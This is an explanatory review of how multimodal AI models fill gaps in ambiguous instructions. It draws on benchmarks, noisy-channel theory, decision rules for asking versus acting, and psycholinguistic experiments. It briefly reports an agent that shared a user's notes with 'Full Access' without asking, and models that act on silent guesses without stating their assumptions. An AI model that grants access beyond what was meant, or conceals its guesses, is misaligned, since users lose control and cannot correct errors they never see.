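# How multimodal AI models fill gaps in incomplete instructions and misread what users mean

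## What it means for a model to fill a gap in an instruction

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text together and produces text. People use these models to ask about photographs, read documents and work through tasks on a screen. Models that also take sound are called omni-modal. Some robots run on a related kind of model, the vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. People tend to phrase requests to all of these models as they would to someone standing next to them, so they leave things out. An incomplete instruction doesn't fully specify what the user wants, because the user omitted something or left it vague, or because an error was introduced before the instruction reached the model. Gap filling means supplying the missing part from context, whether correctly or not.

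"Turn off the computer and store it away" is an incomplete instruction when the desk in front of the speaker has several computers on it. The example comes from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a suite of tests built from requests that look valid until one compares them with the picture. The phrase "the computer" needs a referent, meaning the thing in the world or the picture that a word or phrase stands for, and several objects on this desk qualify. "It" is ambiguous for the same reason. "Away" also leaves a gap, since the instruction doesn't say where to store the computer, though few listeners would hesitate over that.

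A colleague in the room could probably work out which machine the speaker meant. The speaker might be looking at it, or the two might have agreed that morning to put the old laptop into storage. That agreement is part of their common ground, which is what two speakers have established that they both understand, not just what they can both see. A photograph of the desk shows a model the machines but gives it no information about what the colleagues agreed.

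### From a picture and a sentence to a reply

Most vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the encoder divides a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The model then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Tokens are the units of input that a language model processes; in text, a token is usually a word or part of a word. Each visual token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a small laptop at the back of the desk may take up only two or three tokens.

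The connecting network converts the visual tokens into the same numerical format as the text tokens. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating medical reports from images, calls the converted tokens "visual words". They usually come first, followed by the user's text. In the desk example, the combined sequence has 256 image tokens and about eight instruction tokens.

The language model continues this line. In the notation of *Vision Inference Former* (2026), Z stands for the whole input and o₁, o₂, … for the tokens of the reply. At step l the model computes

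p(oₗ | o₁, …, oₗ₋₁, Z)

which is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the picture, the instruction and the reply so far. The software picks a token, appends it and repeats the step. The probabilities always add up to one, so there is always something to pick. No part of the procedure checks whether Z was complete. Strike out the word "computer" and the same calculation runs on a slightly shorter line. "Which computer do you mean?" is just another string of tokens here, and it comes out only if training has made it likely enough.

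Training mostly makes answers likely, because developers adjust the model to give a high probability to each next token of an example reply. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that they leave visual tokens out of the error they are trying to reduce, so the model learns to produce only text. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes visual instruction tuning, the stage that uses pairs of images and texts to teach the model to follow requests about pictures. If nearly every pair matches a clear question with its answer, the model will continue with an answer. Yan and colleagues point out that developers still mostly train and test on pictures and instructions that fit each other perfectly: the object is there, only one thing matches the phrase, and the task is feasible.

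Later training on human ratings may strengthen the habit. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) argue that this training rewards replies that raters find helpful, and that models stop expressing doubt where it earns no reward. They tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 1,000 written questions without pictures, 575 of them ambiguous. Between 80 and 95 per cent of the replies were plain answers, with no clarifying question or refusal. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, however, most models flagged 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. They also flagged many clear questions, so part of that score reflects a tendency to answer "ambiguous". The experiment shows a gap between how models judge a question and how they reply to it, but it does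 not test whether rewards cause that gap, because Su and Cardie compared finished models and did not vary their training.

### Kinds of incomplete instruction

Gaps differ in what the model has to supply, and the desk can illustrate each kind.

| Kind | Example | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Missing word | "Turn off the and store it away" | The noun |
| Vague word | "Turn this off" | The referent of "this" |
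| Phrase that fits several objects | "Turn off the computer", with three on the desk | The choice among the three |
| Misspelled or misheard word | "Turn off the commuter" | The word the user intended |
| Absent object | "Turn off the computer", with only a lamp on the desk | A reason why nothing fits |
| No instruction | A photograph of the desk and no text | The whole request |

When three computers are on a desk, the phrase "the computer" is ambiguous only if it fits two or more of them equally well. If one is a laptop and the others are heavy desktop machines, an instruction that ends with "store it away" more likely means the laptop, so the second half of the instruction fills the gap in the first. *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026), a dataset of ambiguous questions about photographs, gives a similar case, in which "What toppings are on this?" is asked about a picture where only a hot dog could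 have toppings. *FOCUS* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of ambiguous sentences with pictures, separates sentences that general knowledge can resolve, such as "the fish ate the worm because it was tasty", from those that require the picture, such as "the girl attached the sticker to the notebook. It is yellow".

The misheard "commuter" calls for a different kind of inference. In what linguists call a noisy channel, the words received may differ from the words intended, so a listener must infer the intended ones. Here the inference is easy. "Commuter" is one letter away from "computer", and because people do not ask others to switch off commuters, the literal reading has a prior (its probability before the listener takes the words into account) close to zero.

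When an instruction refers to an object that isn't in the picture, the model can't fill the gap by choosing among the things in view. The user may be wrong about what is on the desk, or may be calling a monitor a computer, and the right reply depends on which. When there is no instruction, the model has only the picture to go on. It could reasonably describe the desk or ask what the user wants.

### Why people leave gaps

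Leaving things out saves effort and usually does no harm. *Dealing with Semantic Underspecification in Multimodal NLP* (Pezzelle, 2023) is an early account of the problem that semantic underspecification poses for models that handle pictures. Linguists use the term for a signal that conveys only part of the information needed for communication to succeed. Pezzelle's example is "They put the flowers there". A listener who follows the speaker's nod towards a vase of tulips on the windowsill understands it at once, while a fully specified version would have to mention the colour of the vase, the windowsill and the hallway. Drawing on the linguist Stephen Levinson, Pezzelle argues that it takes less effort for a listener to infer the missing details than for a speaker to spell them out. On this view, underspecification makes language efficient, and a system that cannot handle it has not mastered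 the language people use.

Pezzelle then tested vague sentences on CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that only scores how well a text matches a picture. "The woman is standing above the two packed suitcases" scored 0.86 with its photograph. Replacing "the woman" with "they" lowered the score to 0.74, and "They are doing something here" scored 0.46, although all three sentences fit the scene. For 82 of 100 pictures, at least one of ten descriptions borrowed from other pictures outscored that last sentence. Pezzelle offered these tests only as an illustration. They started from the 100 best-scoring descriptions out of 495, so almost any rewording was likely to lower the scores. The result with borrowed descriptions is more telling, because those descriptions were mostly false. CLIP gave vague sentences lower scores, whereas later models accept them and answer.

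Developers want models to fill gaps in instructions. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, includes the question "What are some popular colleges in Rochester?" (OpenAI, 2025), which could refer to the Rochester in New York or the one in Minnesota. The approved reply assumes New York and invites a correction. OpenAI classes a reply that only asks which city the user means as a violation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company's models should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several. It also tells the model to look for the most plausible interpretation and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

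### Confident misreading

Confident misreading happens when a model fills a gap in an instruction with something the user did not intend, then acts on it without asking, listing alternatives or mentioning that it guessed. Suppose the model shuts down the large machine in the middle of the desk and reports that the computer is off, but the user meant the old laptop beside it. A likely cause is salience, which is how much an object stands out in a picture, for instance because of its size or central position.

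If the user had meant the large machine, the same silent choice would have been correct by luck. A guess among three equally plausible computers is right one time in three, and when it is right, the user never learns that the model was guessing. Silent guesses therefore outnumber misreadings, and only someone who knows what the user meant can tell which guesses were misreadings.

A wrong guess matters more when the model acts instead of replying. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that had to share notes with someone the user knew only slightly. The instruction didn't specify the level of access, and the agent shared the notes with the default setting, "Full Access".

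Confidently misreading an instruction is a different fault from misperceiving the picture. A model that counts two computers where there are three has made an error of perception, but one that counts all three and switches one off without mentioning the ambiguity has perceived the picture correctly and guessed what the user meant. A paired test can separate these faults by changing only the instruction or only the picture and comparing the two results. For example, if the model fails on "Turn off the computer" but handles "Turn off the silver laptop" correctly on the same photograph, the error comes from how it filled the gap in the first instruction.

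Jang and Kim scored replies separately for faithfulness to the picture and for handling of ambiguity. GPT-5's replies were faithful in 98.4 per cent of cases. It listed the possible readings in only 0.33 per cent of cases where there were two or three, and asked for clarification in only 0.78 per cent of cases where the scene was so crowded that it should have asked. It also scored under 1 per cent on questions like the one about toppings, but that score is weaker evidence of misreading. The reference answer explains that "this" refers to the hot dog before naming the mustard and ketchup, so a reply of just "mustard and ketchup" would probably lose the point even if it understood the question correctly. The dataset also doesn't record what a real user had in mind. The scores do show that GPT-5 describes pictures accurately but almost never acknowledges that a question has several readings.

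The evidence from Zhou and colleagues is less clear. Five of the six models they tested detected objects with more than 97 per cent accuracy, yet none resolved more than 60 per cent of the ambiguous sentences. The researchers conclude that the models fail to combine what they detect with what the sentence leaves open. Their control weakens this conclusion, because the best model still answered only 68.5 per cent of the question pairs correctly when asked about the picture alone, without the ambiguous sentence. Telling whether two people are holding the same book is harder than detecting a book, so some of the failures probably came from misreading the picture.

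### The possible responses

Faced with the three computers, a model has five options:

- It can act or answer directly, by shutting one of them down and reporting that it is off.
- It can name its assumption: "I'm taking this to mean the laptop by the window. Tell me if you meant another."
- It can list the alternatives, for instance by explaining how to shut down each machine.
- It can ask a clarifying question, which is a question back to the user about what they meant.
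- It can decline, and say that it cannot carry out the request as it stands.

OpenAI's Model Spec allows a model to combine these. Its general rule is to weigh how bad a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question, and to look for the missing information in the context before asking. For example, teams in San Francisco, New York and Japan are all called the Giants, so a model asked "Who's on the roster of the giants?" should ask which team the user means if it has nothing else to go on. Stored memory of earlier conversations can partly fill the role that common ground plays between people, so if it identifies the user as a San Francisco fan, the model may simply answer.

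Listing the possible readings spares the user a round of questions. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, propose a single reply that gives each reading with its answer. This works for a question about toppings, but less well for an instruction to switch something off, because the user still has to choose before anything can happen. Even for questions, people disagree about when to list and when to ask. When Jang and Kim had people choose a response for 200 of their examples, the choices matched the dataset's label in 48 of 50 cases with one obvious referent, but in only 32 of 50 cases meant for a list and 32 of 50 meant for a clarifying question.

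Declining to answer avoids a wrong answer, but it can still be a mistake. If a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and wants to know what the pill is for, the reply OpenAI approves is to ask for the name on the label. A flat refusal and a guess that it looks like ibuprofen both count as violations. OpenAI's Model Spec still ranks giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong answer, and ranks a confident wrong answer last. OpenAI has since revised the document. The August 2026 changes cover, among other things, how models should treat false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

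Published rules on handling ambiguity do not guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* advises developers to instruct the model in their prompts to point out an ambiguity, then either ask up to three questions or give two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions. Developers would have little use for that advice if the model did this reliably by default.

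## Theory: how a listener should guess at missing words, and when to ask

Whether a model should guess or ask depends on how likely its best guess is to be right and how serious a mistake would be. Psychologists of language have a formula for that likelihood, and decision theorists have a rule for combining it with the seriousness of a mistake. Both describe an ideal listener, so they provide a standard for judging people and models.

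### The noisy-channel rule

The formula treats the words that arrive as evidence of what the speaker meant. Ryskin, Gibson and Kiran (2025), in *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, trace the idea to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They state it using Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence:

P(intended | received) ∝ P(received | intended) × P(intended)

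The term on the left is the probability that the speaker intended a certain message, given the words received. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener multiplies the two terms on the right for each possible message, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one.

P(intended) is the prior, the probability of the message before the listener receives any words. P(received | intended) is the likelihood, the probability that the listener would receive these words if the speaker intended that message. It depends on how often people misspeak or mistype and on how noisy the surroundings are. According to *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* (Qian and Levy, 2026), a message has a higher likelihood if fewer and more common errors would turn it into the words received.

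A standard example is "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Taken literally, the candle receives the daughter, but the sentence makes sense if the writer dropped "to" before "the daughter". The literal reading has the higher likelihood because it requires no error. But dropping a short word is a common slip, and mothers give candles to daughters far more often than the reverse, so the sensible reading's higher prior outweighs its lower likelihood, and many readers do understand the sentence that way. "The girl was kicked by the ball" makes sense only if the two nouns have changed places, which is a rarer slip, and readers mostly take it literally. Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, describe a trade-off in which a repair can be more extensive the more it raises the prior.

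### How a picture changes the guess

A picture changes the prior for a missing word. Suppose a user tells a household robot to fetch something, but a slamming door drowns out the start of the word and the robot hears only "-ate". Its camera shows a plate on the table, while a crate in the hallway and a slate in the kitchen are out of view. The picture makes "plate" more probable, because people often ask for things that they and the listener can both see.

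They don't always do so, and the prior has to allow for that. If users ask for something in view eight times out of ten, the plate gets a prior of 0.80. The remaining 0.20 is split between things out of view, say 0.15 for the crate and 0.05 for the slate. The sound that got through fits all three words equally well, so these probabilities don't change and the plate is the best guess, at 0.80.

Now suppose that no door slams and the robot hears "crate" clearly. A speaker who meant "crate" would very probably make that sound (a likelihood of 0.90), and one who meant "plate" or "slate" rarely would (0.02 each). Multiplying the crate's likelihood by its prior gives 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135. The products for all three objects add up to 0.152, so the clear word rightly outweighs the picture, and the probability of the crate is 0.135 / 0.152, or about 0.89.

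The last two columns of the table show how the result changes when the robot overestimates how often people ask for what is in view and gives the plate a prior of 0.99.

| Object | Likelihood of a clear "crate" | Reasonable prior | Result | Excessive prior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.105 | 0.99 | 0.732 |
| Crate | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.888 | 0.008 | 0.266 |
| Slate | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

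The robot now fetches the plate, although the user clearly said "crate". To see why, we can separate what the words contribute from what the prior contributes, as *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) does when comparing two readings. The clear word favours the crate over the plate by 45 to 1 (0.90 against 0.02). The reasonable prior favours the plate by only about 5 to 1, so the crate wins. The excessive prior favours the plate by about 124 to 1, which outweighs the evidence from the word.

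A scene can mislead people too. In an experiment that Wu and Cai describe, listeners who had been clicking on imaginary creatures heard "click the ferry". "Ferry" sounded like "fairy" in their dialect. The listeners were more likely to click a mermaid instead of the ferry when the speaker was non-native.

A picture can also affect the likelihood, because speakers choose their words to fit the scene. Someone who sees two plates is more likely to say "the blue plate" than "the plate". We can ignore this effect in the example because there is only one plate on the table.

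### When to ask

The most probable reading may still be too uncertain to act on. Suppose that fetching the wrong object wastes 10 units of the user's time and patience, and answering a question takes 1. If the robot's best guess has probability p, acting on it has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p). Asking a question that settles the matter has a loss of 1 whatever p is, so the robot should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.1. With the plate at 0.80, acting has an expected loss of 2, so the robot should ask. At 0.95 the expected loss is 0.5, so it should act. Even with the clearly heard "crate", at 0.89, the expected loss is 1.1, so the robot should still ask.

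*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) calls this expected loss from acting the expected regret. For each goal the speaker might have, the regret is the payoff of the best action minus the payoff of the action being considered. Expected regret is the average of these differences, weighted by the probability of each goal.

They also examined whether people behave this way. In one experiment, participants imagined situations such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and rated how likely they would be to act or to ask. Ratings for asking were about 20 points out of 100 higher with two options than with one, but a third option made no further difference. They rose by only 4 to 5 points when the possible mistake was more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The ratings thus moved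 in the direction that the rule predicts. The experiment cannot show whether people gave the seriousness of a mistake the right weight, because the scenarios did not quantify it.

How confident a robot should be before acting without asking depends on how bad a mistake would be, so a fixed confidence level cannot replace the calculation. If the penalty for fetching the wrong object is 2, the robot should ask only when the chance of error exceeds 0.5. If the penalty is 100, it should ask when the chance exceeds 0.01. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Value of Information* that a model estimate how much the answer to each possible question would improve its eventual action, and ask only if the improvement outweighs the penalty for asking.

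This method also applies to questions that only partly resolve the ambiguity. The robot could ask, "Is it in this room?" A yes would identify the plate, and a no would make the crate the best guess, with a 0.75 chance of being right. The overall chance of error would fall from 0.20 to 0.05, and the expected loss from 2 to 0.5. This reduction of 1.5 is greater than the loss of 1 from asking, so the question is worth asking. "Which one do you mean?" is better still, because it removes the full expected loss of 2 for the same loss from asking.

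The calculation changes again if the user can correct the robot afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this possibility into the rule. If the user sees the robot reach for the plate and calls out "no, the crate", the penalty for the mistake may be 2 instead of 10. At 0.80 confidence, acting immediately then carries an average penalty of 0.4, which is less than the penalty for asking a question. In the paper's tests with simulated users, a system that made this calculation asked fewer questions once users could correct it, while the comparison methods asked more.

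However, users can correct only the mistakes they notice, which is a good reason for a model to state its assumption when it acts. A sentence like "I'll bring the plate" takes the user a second to hear and makes a mistake much easier to correct.

### Three faults behind a wrong guess

A robot that brings the plate when the user wanted the crate may have one of three faults, or several at once.

**The prior can be too strong for what is visible.** The robot that starts by giving the plate a probability of 0.99 has this fault. The fault can also prevent questions. When the door drowns out the start of the word, the robot calculates a 1 per cent chance of error, but the real chance is 20 per cent. It would be right not to ask if its estimate were correct. Its rule for asking is sound, but its wrong prior makes it seem unwilling to ask.

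**A poor model of how errors change words.** A robot might have the reasonable prior of 0.80 for the plate but treat a clear "crate" as weak evidence, with likelihoods of 0.40 for the crate and 0.20 for each of the others. The plate is then the most likely object, at about 0.70. Wu and Cai point out that as distrust of the words grows, the result approaches the prior and goes no further. Distrust alone could never lift the plate above 0.80 here, so a robot that is 95 per cent sure of the plate after a clear "crate" must also have too strong a prior.

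Removing the picture helps distinguish these two faults. If all three objects are then equally probable, a robot that interprets the sound properly will be about 96 per cent sure of the crate, while one with the weakened likelihoods will be only 50 per cent sure.

A model can also trust the words too much. If it made no allowance for typing errors, it would take "Turn off the commuter" literally. Which words are likely to be confused depends on the type of error. In Wu and Cai's example, an accent can make "ship" hard to tell from "sheep" but not from "elephant", whereas a speaker who sometimes substitutes unrelated words might say "ship" and mean "elephant". People seem to learn such patterns, since Qian and Levy found that readers' expectations about one kind of grammatical slip broadly matched how often speakers make it.

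**A failure to ask despite real uncertainty.** The robot correctly gives the plate a probability of 0.80 but fetches it without asking. The models that Su and Cardie tested may have this fault, because they flagged many questions as ambiguous when asked to check for ambiguity but otherwise answered them without comment. More reasoning does not necessarily help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low". They infer that the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer without considering whether a question would be useful.

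### Common ground

A prior of 0.99 for the plate is too high if the only evidence is that the plate is in view. It could be right if the user and the robot had just discussed that plate for five minutes. The theory of common ground, which the psychologist Herbert Clark developed with several colleagues, explains the difference. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes common ground as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. "Mutual" means that both parties know something and know that they share it, as they would after that discussion.

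People build common ground through a process called grounding. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's model (*Referring as a collaborative process*, 1986), the speaker offers a noun phrase, and the speaker and listener repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. They try to minimise their joint effort, so the speaker usually starts with a simple phrase and the listener accepts it by letting the conversation continue. Clark and Krych (2004) describe the aim as a mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for the current purpose.

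Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of Don, who emails Michael an invitation to a restaurant. Don waits for evidence that Michael has received the message, understood it and agreed, because sending it does not by itself make the plan common ground. Michael replies before looking for a cab.

On this account, a speaker who says "turn off the computer" is making a first proposal and counts on the listener to object if it is not specific enough. People treat continuing the conversation as a sign of acceptance, so when a model silently picks one of three computers and carries on, the user has reason to believe it knew which one they meant. If the guess was wrong, the misunderstanding may carry over into later instructions, such as "now store it away". Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, note that common ground changes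 as a conversation proceeds, so a good listener must also revise the prior after each turn.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists several habits that hinder grounding between people and AI. They include replying in a single turn, writing at excessive length, leaving the person to do most of the work of reaching an understanding, and giving neither side recognisable evidence that they understand each other.

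### One model for listening and speaking

The noisy-channel rule in its basic form covers only the listener. Wu and Cai's rational-interlocutors model uses a single calculation for listening and speaking. In this model, each person holds three beliefs about the other:

- Identity covers attributes such as age and dialect, which affect what the partner is likely to mean and which words they use. From a British speaker, for instance, "bonnet" probably means the cover of a car engine, and from an American a hat.
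- Fidelity is how reliably the partner's words match their meanings. At a fidelity of 0.9, nine utterances in ten come out close to their usual form and one in ten comes out as something unrelated.
- Knowledge is how closely the partner's messages keep to what a well-informed speaker would mean.

In the noisy-channel formula, identity and fidelity determine the likelihood, and identity and knowledge determine the prior. A speaker reverses this calculation, choosing the utterance that gives the partner the best chance of recovering the message, after a penalty for effort.

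Low fidelity explains a puzzling pattern in earlier experiments. People rely less on the words of a speaker with a strong foreign accent, yet they take more trouble over their own words when they address someone less fluent. Low fidelity makes the partner's words weaker evidence, and it makes the partner more likely to misunderstand a short phrase. The model also predicts that if the partner understands very little, the speaker should go back to saying less, because each additional word helps so little.

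The same reasoning applies to how people address machines. Wu and Cai suggest that a speaker might say "the cup" to a competent adult but "the red cup on the table" to a voice assistant that often mishears. If so, users who come to trust an AI model will give it shorter instructions with more gaps, and better models will get more ambiguous requests. Fluent replies could lead users to trust a model too early. The rational-interlocutors model assumes a partner speaks and understands equally reliably, but Wu and Cai acknowledge that people may still expect a machine with fluent output to mishear.

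Wu and Cai developed their model to explain already published findings, some of them their own, and they chose the numbers behind its curves for illustration. They propose four predictions that could test the model, including that people who learn to distrust a speaker's words will also explain themselves more fully to that speaker.

### Limits of the theory and a rival account

The noisy-channel theory describes what a rational listener would do, not necessarily what a given model computes. Qian and Levy place their version at the "computational level", the neuroscientist David Marr's term for an account of the problem a system solves rather than the steps it takes. The next-token calculation in a vision-language model has no explicit step that multiplies a prior by a likelihood. If the model's answers fit the formula, it behaves like a rational listener but may compute those answers differently.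 If they do not fit, the three faults describe how its behaviour differs from a rational listener's, but they do not identify the cause inside the network.

The formula is also hard to refute unless researchers measure the prior separately, because a suitable choice of prior can make almost any reading look rational. Even then, the conclusion can depend on how they measure it. Qian and Levy estimated how heavily people weight the prior, on a scale where 1 matches the formula. The estimate was about 4.1 when they took the prior from the ratings of 14 people, which suggests that people rely on it too much, but about 0.56 when they took it from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which would suggest that people rely on it too little.

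A rival theory, the "good enough" account of the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues, holds that people often process a sentence only as far as the task requires. They use shortcuts that usually work but sometimes produce a wrong reading. For example, people who read "The dog was bitten by the man" often make mistakes about who bit whom. According to the good-enough account, they relied on what dogs usually do and skipped some of the grammar. A noisy-channel theorist would say they inferred that the writer had made an error.

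A good-enough listener who hears "the -ate" and sees a plate might choose the plate and stop looking. This listener picks the same object as the rational listener but never considers the crate, and so feels no uncertainty that could prompt a question.

The two accounts make different predictions when an alternative becomes more probable. If the user has mentioned packing for a move, a rational listener should become less sure of the plate, but a listener who stops at the first match should be no less sure. Qian and Levy tested a similar prediction with sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed", where the writer may have meant "is" or "gifts". People's corrections varied with how plausible the alternatives were, which is evidence against the simplest form of the good-enough account. Qian and Levy accept that plausibility also plays a role in some versions of that account.

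Their participants were looking for errors to correct, though, and may have read more carefully than usual. Bader and Meng found that the task can change the result. People often swapped the nouns when asked to correct implausible German sentences, but their answers to yes-or-no questions about such sentences gave little sign that they had considered a swap.

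## Experiments with corrupted sentences on people and language models

In *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) used sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" in reading experiments to test four predictions of the noisy-channel account. Readers should lean towards a plausible meaning, especially when it requires only a small change to the wording. They should more readily assume that a word is missing than that one has been added. They should correct more when errors are common, and less when people often mean implausible things.

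### The candle and the daughter

Participants read each sentence and answered a yes-or-no question about it. After the candle sentence, the question was "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" A literal reader would answer no, so a yes suggests that the participant mentally put back the missing "to".

*Language processing over a noisy channel* (Gibson, 2016), a lecture on this research, describes the design. The team made implausible sentences by swapping the roles in sensible ones, using five pairs of constructions. Some sentences, like the one about the candle, were one word away from making sense. Others, such as "The ball kicked the girl", which lacks "was" and "by", were two words away. Each basic experiment mixed ten implausible sentences with 70 plausible ones. The table gives the share of implausible sentences that people read literally.

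| Implausible sentences | Other sentences in the experiment | Read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Two words away from a sensible one | Plausible | 93.4% |
| One word away | Plausible | 56.1% |
| One word away, with a word missing | Plausible | 46.0% |
| One word away, with an extra word | Plausible | 66.1% |
| One word away | Half of the fillers contain errors | 42.7% |
| One word away | Many more are implausible | 72.6% |

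People gave the sensible meaning to about 44 per cent of the sentences that were one word away, but to fewer than 7 per cent of those that were two words away. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because Bader and Meng note that people answered almost perfectly when the candle sentence and others like it were worded plausibly. MIT News' *Decoding ‘noisy’ language in daily life* gives another example that is two words away, "Onto the cat jumped a table", which readers almost always took literally.

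The difference between missing and extra words follows from what Gibson and colleagues call the size principle. A writer who drops a random word from "The mother gave the candle to the daughter" will drop "to" one time in eight, but a writer who adds a random word will hardly ever add "to", because it could be any word in the vocabulary. Accidentally dropping "to" is therefore more likely than accidentally adding it. Incomplete instructions often lack a word, which is the kind of error people repair most readily.

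Readers also adjusted to the sentences around the test items. In one version, the team put errors into 30 of the 60 filler sentences by dropping a short grammatical word, adding one, or swapping nearby words. Literal readings fell from 56.1 to 42.7 per cent. In the noisy-channel formula, this changes the likelihood, since a reader who keeps meeting errors has reason to expect another. In a different version, the team raised the share of implausible sentences from 1 in 8 to 5 in 16, and literal readings rose to 72.6 per cent, as expected if readers raise the prior for strange messages. The rise may also have occurred because readers who had seen dozens of absurd sentences worked out that the test was about grammar and started answering literally.

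Gibson's lecture also covers listening experiments in which two speakers each recorded the implausible sentences with and without a foreign accent. Listeners made more allowance for errors when the speaker had an accent. The accent raised sensible readings by about 20 per cent for sentences like the one about the candle, and by about 15 per cent for ones like "The businessman benefited the tax law". It made no significant difference for sentences like "The ball kicked the girl", where listeners would have had to supply two missing words.

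### Mishearing in noise

In *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise*, Van Os, Kray and Demberg (2021) used real noise at varying levels, whereas readers of a printed sentence have to imagine it. Their 87 participants, German speakers aged 18 to 68, heard sentences in quiet or over café chatter. They then saw the sentence on a screen without its last word, typed the word they had heard, and rated their confidence from 1 (a guess) to 4 (completely certain).

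In half of the sentences, the researchers had replaced the last word with a similar-sounding one that made no sense there. In one German sentence, they replaced "Liege" (lounger) with "Liebe" (love), so that it read, in translation, "At the pool in the hotel there was only one free love left". A participant who typed "Liege" had misheard "Liebe" as the word that fitted.

Participants made 174 such mishearings in quiet, 646 when the noise was as loud as the word, and 618 when it was 5 decibels louder. We can't turn these counts into exact rates, because the paper analyses 6,480 answers, but 87 people hearing 60 sentences each could have given at most 5,220. Still, the number of mishearings more than tripled with noise. Practice may explain part of the difference, since participants always heard the quiet sentences last and got slightly better at catching the odd endings over time.

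The louder noise did not produce more mishearings of this kind, but answers that matched neither word rose from 250 to 549. Most of those answers didn't fit the sentence, and the ones that didn't fit tended to sound closer to the real word than the ones that did. So even in heavy noise, people were often trying to report the sound and not just guessing a word that fit the sentence. They also relied more on context when the sound was harder to make out. Noise easily covers the short burst of a "p", "t" or "k", and participants misheard words that differed in such a consonant more often than words that differed in a vowel.

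The confidence ratings are the result closest to this report's subject, confident misreading. On average, participants rated their confidence at 3.49 out of 4 for correct answers, 3.00 for mishearings and 1.76 for answers that matched neither word. So when they heard the expected word instead of the real one, they were nearly as sure as when they heard correctly. Most mishearings happened in noise, where participants were also less sure of their correct answers, so the difference was probably smaller at equal noise levels.

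Earlier studies had found that older adults are especially confident in their mishearings, an effect known as false hearing. Van Os and colleagues found no sign of it, and in the loudest noise their older participants were less confident than the younger ones. However, their older group had an average age of 53, compared with 71 in one of the earlier studies. Age also had a limited effect on the mishearings themselves, mattering more when words differed in a vowel and having no reliable effect when they differed in a consonant.

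Van Os and colleagues consider mishearing a side effect of sensible inference, because a listener who gets a poor signal should give more weight to context. In *Multiple Solutions to the Same Problem*, Amichetti, White and Wingfield (2016) attribute a similar pattern to effort. They played sentences such as "The rabbit attacked the eagle" to 24 young adults and 24 adults aged 66 to 82, and asked who attacked or who was attacked. The older group followed the literal wording less often. In a second experiment with more complicated sentences, hearing loss reduced literal answers further, while people with better working memory (the ability to hold and process information at the same time) gave more of them. According to the effort explanation, which is close to the "good enough" account, people rely on plausibility because hearing the words takes effort they would otherwise spend on working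 out the grammar. The link with working memory supports this explanation, but a noisy-channel theorist could reply that poor memory is another source of noise.

### Which errors people allow for

Gibson and colleagues measured the size of a repair by counting words. Qian and Levy asked whether people instead keep track of the errors speakers make. In their example, the gift for the kids "are hidden under the bed". Changing "gift" to "gifts" is a smaller repair than changing "are" to "is", so a reader who preferred small repairs would favour the first change, or at least not rule it out. But speakers get the verb wrong more often than the noun.

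In the first of two correction studies, Qian and Levy asked 99 English speakers to each correct 30 such sentences in any way they liked, mixed with 30 that contained other errors. From the corrections and a separate measure of how plausible people found each meaning, they inferred how likely readers thought each kind of error was. These estimates matched speakers' real error rates, which contradicts the idea that people simply prefer the smallest repair. Plausibility also mattered. In "The rug under the chairs are handmade from wool and silk", the writer is much more likely to have meant one rug than several, so both plausibility and the error rates favour changing the verb.

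People are more reluctant to assume that two words have changed places. Swapping the nouns in "The ball kicked the girl" would repair it in one step, but readers hardly ever do so. Bader and Meng describe an experiment by Poppels and Levy in which readers more often gave sensible readings to sentences like "The package fell from the floor to the table", where "from" and "to" may have changed places, than to "The ball kicked the girl", though less often than to the candle sentence. One explanation is that people consider swaps only between short grammatical words. Another, based on Mandarin sentences, is that they don't consider swaps across the main verb.

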